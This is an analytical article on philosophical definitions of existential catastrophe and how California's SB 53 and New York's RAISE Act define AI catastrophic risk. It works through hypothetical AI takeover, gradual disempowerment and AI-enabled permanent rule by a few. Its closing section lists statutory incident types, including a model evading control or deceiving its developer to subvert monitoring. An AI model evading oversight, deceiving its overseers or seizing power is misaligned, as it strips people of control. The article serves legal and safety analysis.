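# Existential Risk and the Legal Definition of AI Catastrophe

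## What existential catastrophe means, and what a legal definition does

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Philosophers developed both terms from the early 2000s onward, and researchers now apply them to nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI).

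California and New York laws regulating the developers of the most advanced AI systems define "catastrophic risk" as the risk of more than 50 casualties, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. One US federal statute uses the term "existential risk", but only for human extinction. Most of the literature on existential risk concerns a wider set of outcomes, including some in which nobody dies. Whether a law could cover those outcomes depends first on what they have in common, and philosophers have given several answers.

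Existential risk can be confused with global catastrophic risk, which is a risk of serious harm to civilization worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. Even specialists use these terms loosely. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a model of pandemic risk in which each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". A reader cannot tell whether one pandemic in ten thousand would end humanity, or whether one in ten thousand would carry some chance of ending it. In a statute, such a mistake would determine who has which legal obligations.

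### Bostrom and Ord

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local population or all of humankind. Its intensity is endurable if people can recover from the harm or live with it, and terminal if the harm kills them or cripples them for good. Car theft, for example, is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

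Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, redefined existential risks as those that could either drive intelligent life from Earth to a "premature" extinction or drastically and permanently destroy its potential for "desirable future development." He added "premature" because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. The addition of "desirable" makes explicit that somebody has to judge which futures are worth having.

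The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." This includes extinction, since an extinct species has no potential left. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but most of the potential must be lost, and a catastrophe still counts if a remote chance of recovery remains. It also doesn't have to look like a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis quotes his example of an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. Their choice causes no immediate suffering but may harm the child for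 life.

These definitions run three ideas together, and anyone who wants to put them into law has to pull them apart.

A harm is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can undo it only at prohibitive cost or over a very long time. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The same empire would be terminal if it never ended. But irreversibility alone is a very weak condition, since every death meets it.

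Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to one person include a lifetime prison sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive but with almost no say in what happens next.

Lost potential is the value of the futures that a catastrophe makes impossible. It is the broadest of the three ideas and the hardest to observe, because those futures will never happen.

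Humanity could lose its potential without being disempowered, for example by freely giving up technology forever. An AI system that ruled forever and governed extremely well would disempower humanity, but humanity might lose little of value.

### Parfit's two wars

The definitions include lost potential largely because of an argument Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

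Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Counting deaths gives the opposite ranking. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times larger. Parfit's reason was the length of the future, since the Earth should remain habitable for something like a billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. Eighty million survivors could rebuild, with nearly all of human history still ahead of them, while the second war would end that history.

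The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. Bostrom suggests they might not, because a society that fell back to a primitive level might find that its predecessors had already burned the coal and oil that were easy to reach. If the survivors never recovered, the war that killed 99 percent would itself be an existential catastrophe. So even an enormous death toll does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential.

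Parfit's conclusion also depends on a view about people who do not yet exist. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that the conclusion follows naturally if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. A legislature is unlikely to settle that dispute, but it may not have to, because Bostrom offers a second reason to treat extinction separately that does not involve the unborn. Safety regulation has mostly grown by trial and error, with new rules after each accident, and nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

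### What happens, or what becomes likely

Greaves surveys ways to make the definition exact. One choice is whether the definition refers to what actually happens (*ex post*) or to what becomes likely (*ex ante*).

On the *ex post* version, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is measured by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Nobody can apply this definition at the time of the event. Suppose a regime takes over the world with the help of AI and looks permanent. If it collapses after thirty years, its takeover was never an existential catastrophe, though everyone had good reason to call it one. The definition also has the odd result of counting some ordinary acts as existential catastrophes. If someone helps a stranger across the road, and through a long chain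 of accidents this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe.

The *ex ante* version replaces value with expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Let A be the expected value of the future before the event, B the expected value given the event, and X the expected value if humanity died out at once and without pain. The event is an existential catastrophe if

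A − B > α × (A − X)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent and would find 50 percent reasonable too.

One of her test cases illustrates the formula. A world dictatorship is almost certain to last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it. If extinction has a value of 0, the expected value of the future before the takeover was 100, and a future under the dictatorship is worth 5, then the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. This is a loss of 94.05 percent, which meets even the 90 percent threshold.

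The same case shows why "potential" is hard to define. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has hardly reduced it, since escape remains possible. On that reading, almost nothing would be an existential catastrophe. Ord has also considered defining potential as what humanity could expect if it acted as well as it could from now on. Greaves objects that many of the feared scenarios are bad precisely because people would not act well. The remaining option is to weigh each possible future by its probability, but she argues that "potential" is then just another name for expected value. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe directly as a large, permanent drop in expected value.

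A definition based on lost expected value must specify whose probabilities it uses and what they are probabilities of. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope it will fall. When they find proof that it cannot, expected value as they calculate it collapses, so a careless definition would count the discovery as the catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by considering what an event would cause and ignoring what it would merely reveal. She favours probabilities that the available evidence supports. She also allows for an alternative that uses objective chances, of the sort a good theory of politics might contain, and measures how far expected value falls between two dates. This is more complicated, but it works better for slow harms because no single event has to account for the whole loss.

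### Sudden and slow catastrophes

AI researchers have not settled whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The standard example is a superintelligent system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, and removes the people who stand in its way. Ord also uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event.

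On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until some trigger makes it collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated video and text have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would be an existential catastrophe by itself, but together they leave the economy, politics and the military so fragile that a modest shock sets off a chain of failures. Lawyers would recognize most of the separate harms as fraud, computer crime or breach of privacy, but the law has no name for the harms combined. Still, the story ends in a visible collapse whose date and trigger an investigator could in principle identify.

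*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that need not end that way. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US economic output as pay, household spending makes up about 70 percent of it, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

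If AI systems come to do most of the work better and more cheaply than people, institutions will no longer depend on people, and people will be less able to steer them deliberately. A strike, for example, has no force when the employer does not need the strikers. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Losses of influence in one area also spread to others, because companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on shaping politics and public opinion to protect it. In the end, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes."

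The milder form of this end state is relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever. They still vote and parliaments still pass laws, but AI systems draft the laws, advise on them and carry them out, and nobody can change course. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, land and energy because the economy puts those resources to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder form as an enormous loss of human potential.

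Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both accounts implausible as forecasts. In Kasirzadeh's story and in that of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Historically, strikes, backlashes and political movements have often slowed a technology or changed its direction. Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people would not notice and resist, and answer that each means of resistance is also under pressure. An automated police force, for instance, could stop a protest before it began. That answer is possible, but it assumes that the pressure comes before people protest. Jedlička's objection lowers the probability of gradual disempowerment, but it does not affect how to classify the outcome if the process did run to its end.

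### The objection from contested values

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), who worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, criticise the definitions themselves. They argue that words such as "potential" and "value" assume a particular moral outlook that prizes technological growth, enhanced human beings and very large future populations. Bostrom's 2013 classification counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress would then fall into the same class as death in a nuclear war next year. They suspect most people would find that strange.

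Ord's definition looks more neutral, because it leaves open what humanity's potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time to decide what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential that nobody has yet defined. They also object, as a judge might, that the definition sets no threshold for how much potential must be lost or how probable it must be that the loss is permanent. Without those thresholds, two careful people can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

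Cremer and Kemp concede, however, that almost everyone can agree extinction should be avoided, even if for very different reasons. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, whatever one thinks of the people who would never be born. Cremer and Kemp therefore recommend that researchers study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of the long-run future.

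One can take that advice further and define the bad outcomes directly, without reference to potential, roughly as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, along with any realistic means to regain it. To test for disempowerment, one would ask largely factual questions about whether people can still use their institutions to challenge important decisions, change the goals that AI systems pursue and revise the arrangements under which those systems operate.

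The reply succeeds for extinction but only partly for disempowerment. As Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, somebody still has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and they themselves treat disempowerment as existential only where it also curtails humanity's future potential. But courts can manage this kind of judgment more easily. They decide whether one company controls another, or whether a signatory acted freely, without a theory of the good life or a ranking of all humanity's possible futures. The direct approach covers fewer cases, however. As Greaves observes, replacing a definition's evaluative words with descriptive ones usually makes it narrower, and the result reflects its author's beliefs about which cases are important.

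### What a statutory definition does

A philosophical definition helps people agree on what they are discussing, while a statutory definition determines when a legal duty applies. If a risk or an event meets the statutory definition, a developer may have to publish a safety plan, report to an agency or hold back a product, and may pay a penalty for failing to do so. The people who apply the definition disagree about ethics and often have money at stake in the result, so vagueness that a philosopher can defend as honest gives them something to litigate.

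Someone also has to be able to apply the definition at a particular time. Some duties come before the event, as when a developer must assess whether a new model could cause a certain harm. Others come afterward, when an official or a court establishes that the harm occurred. Greaves's distinction matters in practice here, because after extinction nobody remains to make the finding, while after a permanent takeover there may still be judges but no one who could enforce their judgments. For existential catastrophe, then, people must apply the definition almost entirely in advance, on the basis of probabilities.

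A legal definition of catastrophe normally specifies a kind of harm, a size and a causal link. A single-incident threshold, like the rule in California and New York, counts only harm of a stated size that arises from one incident. A capability trigger instead applies a rule because of what an AI system can do, before any harm occurs. Existential catastrophe is hard to define by harm, size and causal link. The harm is lost potential, which nobody can list in a table of damages. Its size is a fraction of something unknown, and on the accumulative hypothesis its cause is many separate disruptions, most of them minor and some of them legal.

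### Five test scenarios

Five scenarios bring out the differences between the definitions.

1. **Recoverable disaster.** Attackers use an AI system to shut down hospitals and part of a power grid, and 60 people die. Engineers restore the systems within weeks, and society recovers.
2. **Extinction pandemic.** A small group designs a pathogen with the help of an AI system and releases it. The disease kills every human being.
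3. **Bloodless takeover.** An AI system gains lasting control of governments, banks and armies, and no one is able to remove it. Nobody dies.
4. **Gradual disempowerment.** Over twenty years companies, ministries and courts hand one decision after another to AI systems, and every step is lawful. In the end people still vote and own property, but they can no longer change the course of their societies or take the decisions back.
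5. **Permanent rule by a few.** A small group uses AI systems to seize power over the whole world. The same systems watch the population and put down every revolt, so that the group and its chosen successors rule for good.

| Scenario | Human extinction alone | Lost potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Permanent loss of most expected value (Greaves) | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recoverable disaster | No | No | No | No |
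| 2. Extinction pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Bloodless takeover | No | Yes, unless the AI system creates a good future | Yes, unless the AI system is likely to create a good future | Yes |
| 4. Gradual disempowerment | No | Yes, if the future is poor | Yes, if the future is likely to be poor and one measures the whole period | Yes |
| 5. Permanent rule by a few | No | Yes, if the rule is bad | Yes, if the rule is likely to be bad | Yes, if "humanity" means people at large |

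The recoverable disaster passes the 50-casualty mark but is far from an existential catastrophe on any definition. The extinction pandemic is an existential catastrophe on every definition, with the minor complication that Bostrom refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans specifically. Greaves points out that if other beings with good lives replaced humanity, little value might be lost. A rule about human extinction makes no exception for that case, and few voters would want one.

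Under a definition based on value, whether a bloodless AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the system does with its power. Bostrom listed the case of a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals, and such a future would contain only a fraction of the value that was possible. If the system governed well, the definition might not apply. A definition based on permanent disempowerment applies in either case, which makes it easier to use but also means it covers a future that some people might welcome.

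Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to fit to a definition that requires an event. If each month of the twenty years removes 1 percent of the remaining expected value, no single month's loss comes close to a threshold of 50 percent, let alone 90, but about 91 percent is gone after 240 months. Someone who checks each month separately will never find a catastrophe, even though comparing the first year with the last would reveal it immediately. Bostrom called slow endings "whimpers", and Convergence Analysis holds that a catastrophe may be slow or may pass unnoticed. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does not quite cover this scenario, which has no trigger and no collapse.

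Permanent rule by a few is close to Ord's unrecoverable dystopia, and Bostrom mentioned in 2002 that a small group in command of the first superintelligence might form a world government. Some people keep power in this scenario, so whether "humanity" has lost it depends on whether the word means every person, most people or at least someone. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts Ord's definition and treats extreme concentration of power as a separate worry from AI takeover and the systemic disempowerment of humanity. Loss of control usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A law that covered only loss of control would therefore miss the fifth scenario, because the rulers still control their AI systems.

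## California and New York: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion from one incident

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 and copied California's definition of "catastrophic risk" word for word.

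### The definition, clause by clause

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. The harm is large enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. It must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

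- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material". The words presumably exclude dangers that no competent developer could have anticipated and dangers too unlikely to matter, but the law sets no probability threshold. A developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster cannot tell from the statute whether it covers that risk.

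"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the main cause. If a terrorist kills people with a pathogen, for example, a model that explained how to make it may have contributed materially. *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a Vox article carried by QOSHE, noted that courts would have to work out how to assign fault in practice. The law excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and harm that other software caused without a material contribution from the model.

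Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills nobody but seriously injures 51 people meets the casualty threshold. Damage to "tangible or intangible" property counts toward the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of shares does not.

Under the single-incident clause, harm from separate incidents cannot be added together to reach the threshold. If two unconnected attacks have 30 victims each, neither passes the threshold, even though there are 60 victims in total.

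### What the definition requires of developers

Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they use outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

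Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which the law caps at $1 million per violation.

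New York imposes nearly the same duties as California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's law differs mainly in its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, its penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and its lack of whistleblower protection.

The definition determines which dangers a developer has to write about, but each developer sets its own thresholds for how much danger is acceptable. Neither law has a procedure for blocking a dangerous model before release. The AI company Anthropic has proposed one at the federal level for imminent catastrophes.

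The definition also limits the law's ban on materially misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that it gives companies a reason to avoid the subject, and another replied that they must publish their assessments anyway. Both points apply only to risks within the definition, so a developer that misled the public about gradual disempowerment would not breach this part of the law and has no duty to publish anything about that risk.

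### Where the numbers came from

The thresholds go back to SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. In an early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, the trigger was whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without it. The harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

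By the time the bill passed in August 2024, its central term was "critical harm". ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that the bill prohibited commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill still set no number for "mass casualties". It also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity, and a lawyer could have argued that these included a bloodless takeover. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

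Wiener's next attempt was SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the July 2025 draft in *SB 53* (2025). That draft set the thresholds at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, and the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It also covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whether or not a human was in charge.

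In September, the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) described a narrower bill, which the sponsors had amended to address opponents' concerns. The amendments broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold to 50, but narrowed it by removing "scheme, or course of conduct" and counting a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. They also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

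New York at first used a different definition. New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The act also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

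Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and she signed the changes into law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026). The amending bill, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), repealed the original article, adopted California's definition, and dropped the ban on deployment.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial harm | Must it be one incident? |
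|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

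New York's amended law has a lower casualty threshold than the original, so it is stricter for a single attack with 60 victims. It can be less strict when a model contributes to ten separate attacks with 20 victims each, because the original law could have counted all 200 victims together, while the amended law requires more than 50 from one incident.

The amendment added one kind of conduct that matters for existential risk, a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Wiley describes this clause as covering only evasion that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but that condition belongs to the definition of a critical safety incident. The amending bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, and would be circular if it did.

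### Extinction in the legislative record

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 talked about existential risk more readily than its author did. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, complained in a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She wanted attention to go to existing problems, such as discrimination and misinformation. The Nation (2024) quoted a similar objection from members of Congress and harshly criticized their arguments against the bill.

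The trade group NetChoice called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical". Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited academic research which concluded that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". The bill didn't depend on such a threat, because a developer can contribute to a $500 million cyberattack without threatening humanity.

Wiener (2024) made much the same point in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, telling Lofgren that whatever one thinks of "Terminator" scenarios, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation." He named new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks, and called the resulting harms "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". The careful wording in parentheses keeps extinction in the category without requiring him to defend its probability.

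Some of the bill's best-known supporters used similar language. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned of "severe risks" from the next generation of AI and called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern AI, had also signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

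In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, ignored where people used them, and lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The long extract from his message in the committee's September analysis mentions neither extinction nor irreversible harm. His demands for early action and empirical evidence conflict in the worst case. Regulators can collect evidence on cyberattacks as they happen, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, as Bostrom pointed out about trial and error.

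After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its June 2025 report, the group warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harm. But to define catastrophic risk, the committee drew on the report's principle of "marginal risk", which concerns whether these models create risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. The committee used this principle to explain the three kinds of conduct in the definition. For example, a search engine might point someone to literature on deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide the same person through making a new one. The principle separates AI risks from older risks but does not address whether the damage would be permanent.

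The legislative committee's analysis cited the statement on extinction and named loss of control as one of the concerns behind it. It also quoted a warning that people in control of powerful AI systems might use them to suppress dissent. The bill's registered supporters included the Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The law's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but do not mention extinction.

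### The five scenarios

| Scenario | Large enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recoverable disaster | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI system acted without meaningful human oversight | Depends on the oversight |
| 2. Extinction pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Bloodless takeover | Only through property | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| 4. Gradual disempowerment | Doubtful | No | No | No |
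| 5. Permanent rule by a few | Depends on how they seize power | Depends on how they seize power | Rarely, since the rulers direct the AI systems | Usually not |

The recoverable disaster's 60 deaths exceed the casualty threshold, but whether the law covers it depends on how closely the attackers supervised the AI system. If they directed the system at the hospitals and left it to work, the cyberattack clause applies. If they supervised it closely, the law would not count the risk as catastrophic, because the model did not act without human oversight, evade its users, or provide a weapon of the listed kinds. The July 2025 draft included assistance with a cyberattack, so it would have covered a closely supervised attack. But it required more than 100 deaths and serious injuries combined, or more than $1 billion in damage, so 60 deaths alone would not have been enough.

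The extinction pandemic easily meets every condition, provided the model gave expert-level help that the group could not have found in similar form elsewhere.

#### Is a takeover a loss of property?

The AI system in the bloodless takeover has plainly evaded human control, but nobody has died or been injured. The takeover therefore meets the definition only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

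There is a good argument that an AI system controlling access to people's property worldwide would cause more than $1 billion in property loss. Intangible property normally includes bank deposits, patents and contractual rights. A depositor who can use an account only with the system's permission has arguably lost it, just as the owner of a stolen car has lost it even though it still exists. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The threshold is low for a worldwide event, since $1 billion divided among eight billion people is 12.5 cents each.

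An AI takeover might not meet the $1 billion threshold for property loss. The exclusion for equity means that a fall in the value of companies' shares doesn't count, although a court might see it differently if the system took the shares themselves. A more serious problem is that a takeover need not affect property at all. The system could leave every account, deed and patent with its owner and take control of only the army, the central bank and lawmaking. People would lose the power to govern themselves, which isn't an asset anyone owns or could sell.

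Most realistic takeovers would probably involve enough theft, extortion or frozen assets to meet the $1 billion threshold. Because the definition concerns risks, a developer that foresaw a material chance of such a takeover would have to address it in advance. But the takeover would qualify because of the financial loss, so the definition could cover only one of two equally permanent takeovers if the other caused too little loss.

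A court would also have to treat the takeover as one incident, which is easy if it happens over a weekend but much harder if it takes two years.

#### Twenty years without an incident

Gradual disempowerment does not meet the single-incident requirement because no single transfer of a decision to an AI system causes the final loss of control, and an investigator could not identify a day when it happened. Even in the harsher form that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people struggle to get food and land, a large number of deaths over a decade would not necessarily arise from one incident.

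Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would not solve this. They fit a criminal who commits a series of related frauds much better than they fit twenty years of separate choices by competing firms and governments, which nobody directs. The scenario also fails the conduct test. The AI systems do what people ask, every step is lawful, and no system evades anyone's control, except perhaps at the end, when people discover that they can't reverse the decisions.

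#### Rulers who stay in control

Permanent rule by a small group can fall outside the definition because the group's AI systems obey their users. If the group also supervises them, the clause on autonomous crime does not apply, even if the seizure of power kills thousands. The definition would cover a coup that used a biological weapon made with a model's help, or one in which the group let its systems choose and kill targets on their own. It would probably not cover a coup carried out through surveillance, blackmail and selective arrests, with humans approving each step.

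The exclusion for lawful federal activity makes sense as a limit on what a state may regulate, but it creates a further gap. A group that captured the federal government might also be able to change the law, making its later conduct lawful.

### Does a threshold of 50 already cover extinction?

One defense of the definition is that its threshold of 50 casualties already covers extinction, so a legislature can include extinction without mentioning it or debating whether it is science fiction. Wiener's phrase "not necessarily existential" fits this defense.

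The defense is correct for the extinction pandemic. The low threshold even has a practical advantage, because a developer that prevents its model from helping with a weapon that could kill 60 people will also block much of the help someone would need to kill everyone. It also makes developers deal with smaller disasters that might warn of larger ones.

But the defense covers only deaths that result from a single incident involving one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Humanity could also die out slowly, after losing land and energy to an automated economy, or in a war whose human commanders kept close control of their AI systems. More than 50 people would die in either case, but the definition might not apply. The defense also doesn't apply to the bloodless scenarios, in which nobody dies.

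Even where extinction is covered, the definition treats it like any other catastrophic risk. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 percent chance of contributing to one that kills all eight billion. The first risk amounts to 0.6 expected deaths and the second to 80 million, about 133 million times as many. If 1 percent is "material", each is a "catastrophic risk" and triggers the same duties to assess, describe and report. On Parfit's view, even this ratio understates the difference, because it leaves out everyone who might have lived later.

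A developer could plausibly dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as immaterial and leave it out of its framework. Yet that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, more than 13,000 times as many as a 1 percent chance of 60 deaths.

A court could avoid that result by reading "material" to include magnitude as well as probability. The US Supreme Court set a precedent in securities law when it held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both. SB 53 does not adopt that test, and its wording makes the argument awkward because the definition's only test of scale is whether harm will pass a fixed size. Still, "material" is probably the best word in the definition on which to base an argument about scale.

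The law allows a developer's framework to contain "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company could set a separate tier for extinction and accept far less risk of it. The company would then have to comply with its framework. But the law doesn't require a separate tier, so a company may put 60 deaths and eight billion deaths in the same one.

#### Care in proportion to the risk

Both laws contain a sentence that seems to distinguish the 1 percent risk of extinction from the 1 percent risk of 60 deaths. The California legislature declared in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks." New York's findings use the same phrase. If developers had to take care in proportion to expected deaths, they would have to take vastly more care to prevent extinction than to prevent 60 deaths.

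However, findings explain why a legislature acted and do not ordinarily create duties, though the sentence may help a court interpret an unclear one. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but not simply for taking too little care. Penalties depend on "the severity of the violation", so a court could impose a larger one for a failure that endangered humanity, but only up to $1 million in California.

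The earlier texts made it easier to take the scale of harm into account. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act each prohibited certain uses of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Whether a risk is reasonable normally depends on both the severity and the likelihood of the harm. A judge could have accepted a 1 percent chance of 60 deaths from a model with large medical benefits but rejected a 1 percent chance of extinction from the same model. California and New York gave up the rule that allowed this distinction when they settled on disclosure requirements instead.

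### The Hugging Face breach

A warning system has to work with events smaller than a catastrophe, and SB 53 has a separate definition for this purpose. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
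3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

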